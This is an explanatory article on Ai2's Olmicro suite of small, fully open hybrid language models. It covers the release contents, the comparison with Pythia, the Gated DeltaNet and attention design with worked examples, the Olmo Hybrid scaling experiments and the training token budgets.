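# Olmicro: Ai2's suite of small, fully open hybrid language models

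## What Ai2 released and why

Olmicro is a set of five small language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released on 30 November 2026. The models have 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Ai2 made them for people studying how language models learn, especially academic labs and independent developers without a large AI company's computing budget. According to Ai2's announcement, *Introducing Olmicro*, researchers had asked for small open models they could study on modest hardware. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Ai2 also published most of what went into making the models, including the training data, the code and 1,707 copies of the models saved during training.

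The Olmicro release opened "Beyond the Model", a week in which Ai2 planned four releases from Monday to Thursday. The other three were to be a research agent, a web navigation agent, and a model that handles images as well as text. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes the four-billion-parameter research agent that Ai2 released that Tuesday.

### The basic terms

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are short words or parts of words. During training, software feeds the model a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that really come next, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. That is one training step, and a training run consists of many thousands of them. A model with more parameters can generally retain more. The well-known chatbots run on far larger models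 than the Olmicro models.

All five Olmicro models are base models, which means they have learned to continue text but have not had the further training (post-training) that makes a model follow instructions or reason at length. A base model given a question may well answer it, but it may also continue with more questions. This makes it a poor assistant, but it is better than a post-trained model for studying learning because researchers have one less stage of training to account for.

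A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one moment of its training. WATTBA's *Ai2 opent de training van vijf kleine taalmodellen voor onderzoek* (2026), a Dutch news report, compares a series of checkpoints to photographs of a building under construction. The comparison is good but leaves out that each checkpoint is a working model, so a researcher can test it or continue its training in a different direction.

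A model suite is a group of models of different sizes that share one training recipe. If two unrelated models differ in ability, the cause could be their size, their data, their internal design or some undocumented detail of their training. Comparing models within a suite rules out most of these causes. However, Ai2 trained the larger Olmicro models on more text, so a difference in ability between two sizes could come from the size, the amount of training or both.

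### Fully open and open-weight

Most language models that people call open are open-weight. Their developers publish the final parameters (the weights), often with a technical report, and keep the rest private. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which changes the kinds of questions researchers can investigate.

Suppose a small model can add two-digit numbers. With the weights alone, a researcher can measure how often it gets the sum right, examine what happens inside the network while it adds, and train it further on something else. But the machine-learning writer Cameron Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, calls a model's weights a "shallow snapshot" of its training process. To find out whether the skill developed slowly or within a few thousand steps, the researcher needs copies of the model from before and after it appeared.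 To find out whether the model has a general method for adding or was trained on those same sums hundreds of times, the researcher has to search the training text. The most telling experiment would be to repeat the training with half the arithmetic removed and everything else unchanged, which requires the data, the code and preferably a checkpoint to start from.

Ai2 had already released larger models on these terms. *Olmo 3*, its announcement of a model family released in November 2025, offered the "entire model flow", with a way to trace results back to the training data. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers used that release to train the seven-billion-parameter model again from scratch, with different software and on Google's own chips. Their version matched the original on the training curve and on material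 outside the training set. Ai2's team shares the byline, so this was a collaboration rather than an outside audit. With an open-weight model, the engineers would have had no training data and only the finished model to compare with.

### Pythia, the suite that Olmicro updates

The idea of a suite for research is not Ai2's. The best-known example is Pythia, which the open research group EleutherAI published in 2023. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, observed that the existing work on how models develop during training relied overwhelmingly on models or checkpoints that outsiders could not get. They set conditions for a suite that would serve science:

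- Anyone can obtain both the models and the data.
- For every checkpoint, a researcher can establish exactly which text the model had seen by then, and all the models see the text in the same order.
- The design stays consistent across sizes, and the sizes span several orders of magnitude.

No suite at the time met all of them. By their count GPT-Neo offered 30 checkpoints per model, BLOOM eight and OPT two.

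Pythia has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate passages. That makes 16 models. Each went through about 300 billion tokens and left 154 checkpoints. Where performance and control pulled in different directions, Biderman and colleagues chose control: all the models use the same arrangement of layers, although the usual advice was against that arrangement for models below six billion parameters. (To their surprise it did no visible harm.)

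One of their own experiments shows what such a suite is good for. They changed most of the masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last 7% or 21% of the training text, then trained again over that stretch. The resulting models scored lower on a test of gender bias. Because only the pronouns had changed, that change must have caused the lower scores, which is a stronger conclusion than any survey of finished models could support.

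In another experiment, Biderman and colleagues tested whether a model answers factual questions better when their terms appear more often in its training text. They found this correlation in models of 2.8 billion parameters and up, but only after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of the way through training. In smaller models it was largely absent throughout. Seeing this required models of several sizes, many checkpoints and a searchable body of training text. The researchers also found that a passage's place in the training order does not affect the chance that a model memorises it word for word.

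Researchers still use Pythia. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of how models acquire language, uses 27 Pythia checkpoints, eleven of them from the first 512 steps, and 42 checkpoints of the newer Olmo 3. But Pythia has aged in four ways, according to the technical report on Olmicro. PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a detailed Korean account of the report, describes them.

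The first is weak performance. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and below 5% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Researchers can't study when an ability appears if the model never acquires it. Pythia performs poorly partly because EleutherAI trained it on only 300 billion tokens, to match GPT-3 and OPT. Olmicro's largest model is less than a quarter the size of Pythia's but was trained on 5.27 trillion.

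Pythia's context length, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is 2,048 tokens, or roughly three pages of English. It therefore can't handle long documents. Olmicro's context length is 65,536 tokens (64K).

Pythia is also a standard transformer, in which every layer has direct access to every earlier token. Several newer model families, including Olmicro, are hybrids. For each layer with this full access, Olmicro has four that instead keep a running summary of fixed size. It is not yet known how many of the findings on Pythia apply to hybrids.

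Pythia's remaining limitation is that its models were trained in a single stage, on one broad mixture of text. Developers now commonly add a second stage on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text and a third on long documents, and researchers can't use Pythia to study what these later stages contribute.

Newer small models are much stronger than Pythia, but most are released only as final weights. The strong fully open families, including Olmo 3, start at around seven billion parameters, which makes repeated pretraining experiments expensive. Ai2 wants Olmicro to fill this gap, so PyTorchKR recommends the suite to researchers and graduate students with few chips more than to anyone choosing a model for a commercial service.

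Olmicro does not fully replace Pythia. Its largest model is about ten times the size of its smallest, compared with about 170 times for Pythia, so it falls short of the "several orders of magnitude" that Biderman and colleagues asked for. Pythia also has more checkpoints in total (2,464 across its 16 models), including ten from steps 1 to 512 for each model, whereas Ai2 gives a regular interval of 1,000 steps or more for Olmicro. Pythia may therefore still be better for studying the very start of training.

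### What the release contains

The models and checkpoints are on Hugging Face, and the training code is on GitHub. The table combines the inventories from PyTorchKR and Ai2's page for the series.

| Item | What a researcher can do with it |
|---|---|
| Final weights of the five base models | Run them, test them and adapt them to a task |
| 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, from all three training stages | Look for the point at which an ability appears, or start a new experiment from there |
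| Training states, including the optimizer's | Resume one of Ai2's runs where it left off |
| Training data | Search for what a model has seen, or alter the text and train again |
| Training code | Repeat the training with one thing changed |
| Training logs | Compare a new run with Ai2's own as it proceeds |
| Evaluation outputs | Check the published scores without repeating every test |
| Shorter architecture experiments | Compare design choices under matched conditions |

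The training states include the state of the optimizer, the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Optimizers usually keep running averages of past corrections for every parameter, and a checkpoint that holds only the weights lacks these averages. Training can restart from such a checkpoint, but for a while it will take a somewhat different course from the original run. The weights are enough for testing the model at that point, but in an experiment that compares a changed run with Ai2's unchanged one, the restart would be a second difference between the two.

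The shorter architecture experiments are also useful, because the five released models share one design and comparing them cannot show whether a different design would have done better. Testing that requires networks that differ in design and in as little else as possible.

Ai2 released the models under Apache 2.0, the same licence as Pythia. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute them, including commercially, as long as they keep the licence text and notices and mark any files they change.

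### What it leaves out

Ai2 says it is opening the entire training process, which is a fair description for the base models. Ai2 also trained the models further for mathematics and reports large gains, with the 2.7B model rising from 37.4% to 77.3% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from high-school to competition level. PyTorchKR pointed out on 1 December that the release list included neither these post-trained models nor the post-training code. No announcement of either had surfaced by 5 December, but files can appear on Hugging Face or GitHub without one, so those are the first places to check.

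Researchers can still study how the base models learned, but the omission makes it harder to check the mathematics results or build on them. They can download the model that scored 37.4%, but to examine the one that scored 77.3%, they would have to reconstruct Ai2's procedure from its published description and train the model themselves.

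## Designing the network: four recurrent layers to each attention layer

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector. Every Olmicro layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own, and a sequence mixer, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The sequence mixer is full attention in one layer out of five and Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, in the other four.

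### Full attention

For each token, a full-attention layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The value is the information that later tokens can retrieve, the key is its label, and the query is the label to search for. The layer compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far by taking their dot product (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results). It then converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. If one key matches much better than the rest, the output is almost exactly that token's value, even if the token is thousands of positions back. Each layer has several heads that do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

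This precision takes a lot of computation. The $n$th token requires $n$ comparisons, so a text of $L$ tokens requires $L(L+1)/2$ in total, and doubling its length roughly quadruples the work. The model also has to keep the keys and values in memory as long as the text continues.

### Gated DeltaNet

A recurrent layer also computes queries, keys and values, but it uses each token's key and value to update a fixed-size matrix $S$, called the state, instead of storing them all. The computation per token therefore doesn't grow with the length of the text.

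A matrix can store a value $v$ under a key $k$, where both are column vectors and $k$ has length one. The product $vk^\top$ is a matrix, and multiplying it by $k$ gives back $v$ because $k^\top k = 1$. Multiplying it by a vector perpendicular to $k$ gives zero. One state can therefore hold the sum of several such matrices, and as long as the keys are perpendicular to each other, multiplying the state by one key gives only the value stored under that key.

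The earliest layers of this kind only ever added to the state. But if the keys have $d$ entries, there is room for only $d$ perpendicular ones, and after that the stored items interfere with each other. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined two earlier remedies. A design called Mamba2 fades the whole state at each token, which clears space but fades useful and useless items alike. DeltaNet replaces the item under one key and leaves the rest alone, which is precise but slow to clear the state when a text changes subject. Gated DeltaNet does both:

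$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad \text{output} = S_t q_t$$

- $S_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous token.
- $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state survives. A value near 0 clears nearly everything.
- $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ erases what the state holds under the key $k_t$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, sets how thorough the erasing is.
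- $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ writes the new value under the same key, with the same strength.
- $S_t q_t$ reads the state with the current query.

The layer computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the current token, so training determines when it forgets and what it replaces.

With $\alpha_t = 1$, the update is the same as $S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t (S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)k_t^\top$. The term in parentheses is the difference between the value the state returns for $k_t$ before the update and the value it should return. The update corrects a fraction $\beta_t$ of that error, which is equivalent to one step of gradient descent.

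### An example with two-dimensional keys

Take keys and values with two entries each, and set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1. (Training can only approach these values, but they make the arithmetic clean.) Starting from an empty state, store the value (2, 1) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 3) under the key (0, 1). The state is now

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

with one value in each column. To overwrite the value under (1, 0) with (4, 4), first erase and then write:

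$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this state by the query (1, 0) returns (4, 4), the new value. The query (0, 1) still returns (0, 3). A layer that could only add would have returned (6, 5) for the first key, the sum of the old and new values. With $\beta = \tfrac12$ in the overwriting step, the first key would have returned (3, 2.5), halfway between the old and new values. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and $\beta = 1$, it would still have returned (4, 4), but the value under the other key would have shrunk to (0, 1.5).

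We now store a third value, (1, 1), under the key (0.6, 0.8). Only two keys can be perpendicular in two dimensions, so this key overlaps with both of the others. Reading it back returns (1, 1) as it should, but the key (1, 0) now returns (3.16, 1.72) instead of (4, 4). Real heads are much larger, but any fixed-size state has this problem once it holds enough keys.

The update runs token by token, but the state changes only through matrix multiplication and addition, so software can regroup the steps to speed up training. Yang and colleagues split a text into chunks, handle all the tokens within a chunk with a few large matrix products, which modern chips do very efficiently, and pass only the state from one chunk to the next.

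One limitation is that $\beta_t$ controls both erasing and writing, although a layer might usefully do a lot of one and little of the other. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) uses separate controls for erasing and writing and gets better overall results at 1.3 billion parameters, most clearly in finding items in long texts. Olmicro uses the original Gated DeltaNet.

### The variant with negative eigenvalues

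Ai2 developed Olmicro's design from Olmo Hybrid, a seven-billion-parameter model that it released earlier in 2026. Olmo Hybrid replaces $\beta_t$ with $2\beta_t$ in the erasing step. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, illustrate the effect with the key $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. With $\beta_t = 1$, the original and the doubled versions of the erasing matrix are

$$I - kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

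When applied to the state that held (4, 4) and (0, 3), without writing anything new, the original version replaces both columns with their average. Both keys then return (2, 3.5), and the state no longer contains the difference between the two values. The doubled version swaps the columns, so (1, 0) returns (0, 3) and (0, 1) returns (4, 4). No information is lost, because applying it again would restore the original order.

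An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. Along $k_t$, the original eigenvalue is $1 - \beta_t$, which lies between 0 and 1 and can only shrink the component in that direction. Doubling $\beta_t$ changes the eigenvalue to $1 - 2\beta_t$, which lies between −1 and 1 and can also reverse the component's sign.

Ai2 has not made it clear whether Olmicro keeps the doubling. It may well do so, because Ai2 describes Olmicro as building on Olmo Hybrid, and vLLM's *olmo hybrid*, a reference page for the software that runs the older model, lists negative eigenvalues as the default. PyTorchKR's description of Olmicro's layers does not mention the setting. Anyone whose experiment depends on it can check Olmicro's configuration files for the setting, which is called `linear_allow_neg_eigval` in Olmo Hybrid.

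### Why Ai2 mixes the two kinds of layer

Attention and recurrence have complementary weaknesses. Suppose a short program gives five variables the values 0 to 4, then swaps pairs of them many times. Finding the final value of one variable requires state tracking, because the order of the swaps matters. An attention layer averages over earlier tokens and is poorly suited to applying a long series of changes in order. A stack of attention layers could apply one change per layer, but a longer program would then need a deeper network. Merrill and colleagues cite a proof that no transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem at every length, provided that TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of computational problem, are different, as complexity theorists generally assume.

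A recurrent layer with negative eigenvalues can make each swap directly in its state, but it is weak at recall. Given a long list of zeros and ones and asked for the 36th entry, it can answer reliably only if the whole list fits in the state. Yang and colleagues saw this weakness in their 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet language model, which found a long random code 84.2% of the time when it was hidden in 2,000 tokens of text, but only 27.6% of the time in 4,000 tokens.

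Merrill and colleagues trained four-layer networks on short programs to test both abilities. The table gives accuracy on the swapping task, where guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

| Network | 8 updates | 32 updates | 64 updates | 128 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 28% | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gated DeltaNet only, no negative eigenvalues | 100% | 64% | 21% | 22% |
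| Hybrid | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 100% | 100% | 96% | 36% |

The ranking reversed on the recall task. With a list of 128 bits, the attention-only network and the hybrid scored at or near 100% accuracy, while the purely recurrent network fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A further task combined the two: the model had to follow a program that swaps variables containing positions in a list, then give the list entry at one of those positions. Only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues stayed essentially perfect up to 128 swaps, while the hybrid without them dropped to 57%. Merrill and colleagues also prove that a hybrid can solve this task at any length with a single change from one kind of layer to the other. Either recurrent layers work out the final position and attention then looks up the entry, or attention fetches the entries first and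 recurrent layers then track the swaps among them.

These results come from the best of several runs for each network, and the combined task was very sensitive to the random starting point. They show what each design can learn under favourable conditions, but it may not learn the same thing from ordinary text. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) gives some evidence from actual language models. It found that recurrent layers in hybrids help build the query and attention layers then perform the lookup, both with Gated DeltaNet and with Mamba-2.

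### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Olmo 3 7B was a good basis for Ai2's full-scale comparison. One in four of its layers has full attention, and the others have sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent 4,096 tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet and trained the hybrid on up to six trillion tokens. The experiment therefore compares two ways of limiting full attention. It does not include a model with full attention in every layer.

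Olmo Hybrid reached the same MMLU score as Olmo 3 with 49% fewer training tokens. It reached the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) on web text with 35% fewer. The two models train at about the same speed, so the savings in computing are similar. The savings are large even though the models' final losses on a broader set of texts were close, at 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid and 2.17 for Olmo 3. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so even a small reduction takes many more tokens.

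| Group of tests | Olmo 3, pretrained | Olmo Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Olmo Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| Question answering, written answers | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

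After pretraining, the hybrid was behind on code and written answers. It led in all five groups after mid-training, the second stage of training, which uses more carefully chosen text. On four more tests that Ai2 had not used while developing Olmo 3, the mid-trained hybrid was clearly ahead on two (by 6.5 points on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU) and about level on the other two.

The models differed in their training as well as their layers. According to Ai2's announcement of Olmo Hybrid, the hybrid learned from the improved data mixture made for the larger Olmo 3 32B, so some of the 49% may come from better data. For mid-training, Ai2 also doubled the batch size (the amount of text per training step) and merged the results of two runs, as it had for the 32B model. Merrill and colleagues call the comparison "largely clean", which seems fair, but it cannot isolate the exact effect of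 the architecture.

*Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) also found Olmo Hybrid slightly but consistently ahead of Olmo 3. Most of the other hybrids in that study were newer than the attention-only models they were paired with, so their advantage is harder to interpret.

### The smaller, controlled experiments

Merrill and colleagues removed the differences in data and settings in a series of smaller experiments. They trained a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet network and a 3:1 hybrid at seven sizes from 60 million to one billion parameters, and measured each at five points between 10 and 160 tokens per parameter. They then fitted the results to a standard formula for the loss:

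$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and $A$ and $B$ set how much limited parameters and limited tokens, respectively, add to that loss.

With both exponents fixed at 0.22, $B$ came out at 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. Because $D$ enters the formula only to the power 0.22, the transformer would need $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}$, or about 1.8 times, as many tokens to offset this 12% difference. The differences in $A$ and $E$ were too small to be conclusive.

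This result depends on fixing the exponents. When Merrill and colleagues let them vary, the uncertainty ranges were too wide to separate the designs on any one term. The freer fit projected a saving of about 1.3 times for a model of one billion parameters, 1.7 times at seven billion and 1.9 times at 70 billion. Olmicro's sizes are at the low end of this scale. The same fit predicted the final loss of the full-size Olmo Hybrid to within 0.3%, which supports the curve itself more than it supports a small difference between two curves.

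### A possible explanation, and a problem with it

Merrill and colleagues propose an explanation for why the ability to follow swapped variables might help a model learn general knowledge from less text. They start from an existing theory that predicting text consists of many separate skills, most of them rare, and that a model acquires each skill once it has seen enough relevant examples. They also assume that every architecture can express some of these skills exactly and must approximate the rest. Approximating a skill takes more examples, much as a person who cannot multiply might have to memorise a long list of products.

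Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of skills that an architecture cannot express, $T$ the number of relevant tokens that an expressible skill requires, and $T'$ the larger number that any other skill requires. If every skill reduces the loss equally once the model has learned it, the theory gives

$$B \propto (1-\varepsilon)\,T^{s} + \varepsilon\,T'^{s}$$

with the same exponent $s$ for every architecture. A more expressive network has a smaller $\varepsilon$ and therefore a smaller $B$, while the exponents stay the same. That is the pattern in the experiments. A model that learns some skills more cheaply can also have capacity left over for others, including skills that a transformer could have expressed.

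The architecture experiments that Ai2 published with Olmo Hybrid only partly support this account. They measure performance in bits per byte, roughly how many bits a model is missing about the correct answers for each byte of text, so lower is better. At the one-billion-parameter scale, the hybrid scored 0.669 with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without them. If state tracking were responsible for the gain, removing negative eigenvalues should have hurt. On the other hand, a hybrid using Mamba2, a recurrent layer that cannot track state in this way, scored 0.698, worse than the transformer's 0.682.

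Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. The efficiency gain is so far better established than its cause, and they suggest that Gated DeltaNet may have some other benefit, such as more stable training, or may be more expressive than a transformer even without negative eigenvalues.

The Mamba2 result also matters in practice, because whether mixing in recurrent layers helps depends on their type. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, the Qwen and Kimi hybrids use Gated DeltaNet, while Granite and Nemotron still use Mamba layers.

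### From 3:1 to 4:1

Olmo Hybrid has three recurrent layers for each attention layer. Olmicro has four, so only one layer in five has keys and values to store. In its experiments for Olmo Hybrid, Ai2 tested higher and lower ratios than four to one, but not four to one itself.

| Sequence mixers | 190M | 370M | 600M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.781 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
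| Hybrid, 1:1 | 0.896 | 0.804 | 0.787 | 0.724 | 0.674 |
| Hybrid, 3:1 | 0.891 | 0.799 | 0.754 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Hybrid, 7:1 | 0.892 | 0.803 | 0.748 | 0.721 | 0.675 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.895 | 0.795 | 0.761 | 0.722 | 0.677 |

The figures are bits per byte, averaged over math, code and question answering. The 3:1 and 7:1 hybrids differ by at most 0.006 at each of the seven sizes, so 4:1 is unlikely to do much worse than either. Merrill and colleagues similarly conclude that the exact ratio matters less than the decision to use a hybrid.

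The comparison with the attention-only row needs more caution, because the column headings are nominal sizes and recurrent layers contain extra parameters. The 3:1 hybrid in the 760M column actually has 948 million parameters, so part of its lead comes from being bigger. The fitted formula uses the true counts. Individual results are also noisy, as the odd 1:1 score at 600M suggests.

The case for making Olmicro a hybrid is good but indirect. The small experiments overlap with its three smaller sizes, and the 1.4B and 2.7B models fall between the largest of those experiments and the seven-billion-parameter comparison. But Ai2 trained Olmicro on roughly ten times as many tokens per parameter as the longest small runs, and Merrill and colleagues' fit suggests that with very large token budgets a transformer may make better use of its parameters than a hybrid. The full-scale Olmo Hybrid run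 was a partial test of this, at over 800 tokens per parameter, and the hybrid still came out ahead. However, an average over math, code and question answering is a poor measure of exact recall from long texts, where one would expect a shortage of attention layers to show first.

Olmicro's own scores cannot settle the matter, so it makes sense to look for a closer comparison in the release's shorter architecture experiments.

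### Olmicro's layers and their size

Each Olmicro model repeats a block of four Gated DeltaNet layers and one full-attention layer.

| Model | Blocks | Gated DeltaNet layers | Full-attention layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275M | 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 450M | 3 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 810M | 3 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 1.4B | 4 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 2.7B | 6 | 24 | 6 | 30 |

The smallest model has only two attention layers, which could make it easier to study what those layers do. The 450M and 810M models have the same layer stack but different widths, so researchers can compare them at constant depth, although the larger model was also trained on more text.

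Spreading the attention layers through the network has some experimental support. Merrill and colleagues tried a 3:1 hybrid with most of its attention layers in the middle. It scored higher than the regular pattern only at one billion parameters, by 0.672 to 0.669. They suggest that regular spacing gives every part of the network access to the whole text. Other developers space attention layers differently. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a 654-million-parameter model with 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and six attention layers in a 3:1 pattern, while one of IBM's Granite 4.0 models has four attention layers out of 40.

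Olmicro's attention layers have no separate encoding of each token's position, because the recurrent layers already process tokens in order.

### Gates and normalization

Olmicro multiplies every entry of an attention layer's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Attention weights always add up to one, so without a gate a head returns some mixture of values even when no earlier token is relevant. A gate near 0 suppresses that output. PyTorchKR gives two reasons from the technical report: training stability, and consistency with the Gated DeltaNet layers, which already have output gates. The Olmo Hybrid experiments provide no direct evidence about attention gates because they tested only the gates on the recurrent layers. Removing those made little difference (0.666 without them and 0.669 with them at one billion parameters).

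The gates can become hard to train, however. Each is a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a number that the layer computes. The sigmoid's slope determines how strongly training can adjust the gate, and it falls from 0.25 at $z = 0$ to about 0.007 at $z = 5$. When $z$ is far from zero in either direction, the gate is saturated, meaning that it is almost fully open or closed and training can barely change it.

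Whether that happens depends on how the network controls the size of its vectors. In each sublayer (a sequence mixer or a feed-forward network), Olmo 3 computes $x + \text{Norm}(f(x))$, where $x$ is the sublayer's input, $f$ is its computation, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. This limits what each sublayer adds, but $x$ is the running total of all earlier additions. The 2.7B model has 30 layers, or 60 sublayers. If their additions point in unrelated directions, the total near the top is about $\sqrt{60}$, or nearly eight, times the size of a single addition. A gate that receives a vector this large can easily saturate.

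Olmicro instead computes $x + \text{Norm}(f(\text{Norm}(x)))$, so every sublayer receives an input of standard size. According to PyTorchKR, the technical report's appendix estimates that before training starts, most of the gates in the 2.7B model's deep layers would be saturated with Olmo 3's formula, but hardly any would be with the extra normalization. The estimate does not show how the gates would behave later in training, but starting with most of the deep gates saturated clearly puts a network at a disadvantage.

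### Wide heads and wide layers

Small models often have small heads, but Olmicro keeps the head dimension at 128 in all five sizes to avoid what the technical report calls a low-rank bottleneck. An attention head compares tokens by reducing each one to a query and a key, and the number of entries in those vectors is the most independent ways it can compare them. In a recurrent layer, the number of entries in each key also limits how many mutually perpendicular keys the state can hold. A constant dimension is also useful for research because a head in the smallest model has the same capacity as one in the largest.

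The feed-forward networks are unusually wide. Each expands a token's vector to eight times the model's normal width before reducing it again, compared with three and a half times in IronLLM. Ai2 could have used the same parameters for more layers, but PyTorchKR explains that in small models, extra layers slow down training and use more than extra width does. A chip has to finish one layer before it can start the next, but it can do most of the arithmetic within a wide layer at once. Olmicro 810M is therefore fairly shallow, with 15 layers to the smaller IronLLM's 24. Researchers who trace how a computation develops from layer to layer will have fewer steps to examine in Olmicro, though each step does more computation.

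## Training the five sizes: data, stages and cost

All five Olmicro models went through the same three stages of training. Most of the training is pretraining, which is longer for larger models. According to PyTorchKR, it uses 2,000 tokens for every parameter outside the embeddings. Mid-training and long-context extension then add 100 billion tokens each, regardless of model size.

The embeddings are a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up each input token's vector before the first layer. Researchers often leave embeddings out of tokens-per-parameter rules because a lookup takes almost no computation and the table makes up a much larger share of a small model. Dividing each model's number of pretraining tokens by 2,000 gives its number of non-embedding parameters, which implies that embeddings make up nearly a quarter of the 275M model but only about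 6% of the 2.7B model.

| Model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Pretraining tokens | Total tokens | Share from the last two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275M | 212 million | 423 billion | 623 billion | 32% |
| 450M | 377 million | 754 billion | 954 billion | 21% |
| 810M | 710 million | 1.42 trillion | 1.62 trillion | 12% |
| 1.4B | 1.30 billion | 2.59 trillion | 2.79 trillion | 7% |
| 2.7B | 2.54 billion | 5.07 trillion | 5.27 trillion | 4% |

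### Why small models get so much text

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind studied how best to balance model size against the amount of training text when computation is fixed. They estimated that roughly 20 tokens per parameter was best and trained a model called Chinchilla to test this. Olmicro's ratio is about 100 times as high.

The formula for the loss in the previous section shows where such a ratio comes from. Training computation is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, parameters times tokens, so with a fixed budget, doubling one means halving the other. If both exponents in the formula have the same value $a$, the loss is lowest when the two avoidable terms are equal:

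$$\frac{A}{N^{a}} = \frac{B}{D^{a}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{D}{N} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/a}$$

The budget has dropped out, which is why one ratio can serve for models of every size.

The same formula gives the price of ignoring that ratio. Suppose a developer wants the loss of a compute-optimal model but with 100 times as many tokens per parameter. If the new model has $x$ times as many parameters, it needs $100x$ times as many tokens, and $x$ has to satisfy

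$$x^{-a}\,(1 + 100^{-a}) = 2$$

Merrill and colleagues used $a = 0.22$, which makes $x$ about 0.175. The model can then be less than a fifth of the size, but training it takes 17.5 times as much text and about three times as much computation.

The compute-optimal equivalent of Olmicro 2.7B would have about 14.5 billion parameters and 290 billion tokens of training. This estimate is rough at best, because Olmicro's ratio is far outside the range of the experiments behind the exponent. Pythia's largest model is close to this equivalent, with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, so it should be about as good as Olmicro 2.7B if only size and quantity of text mattered. Olmicro 2.7B is far better, so much of its advantage probably comes from better text, the later training stages and the newer design.

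Tripling the computation to get a smaller model makes sense because the model is trained only once, while a larger model needs more computation for every token it processes. The savings add up for researchers working with a suite, who may test hundreds of checkpoints or train the same model further in dozens of ways.

Olmicro's ratio of training tokens to parameters is also ordinary by current standards. Based on the token counts that Merrill and colleagues list for comparable models, Nemotron-H 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter and Qwen 3 8B on about 4,500. Findings from a suite trained at 20 tokens per parameter might not apply to such models.

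### A fixed ratio or a fixed amount of text

Pythia's models were all trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had more than 4,000 tokens per parameter and the largest about 25. The ratio also fell with size in Ai2's earlier OLMo 2 family. Ai2's documentation page *OLMo 2 0425 1B* lists four trillion training tokens each for the 1B and 7B models and six trillion for the 32B model, or 4,000 tokens per parameter for the 1B model and under 200 for the 32B.

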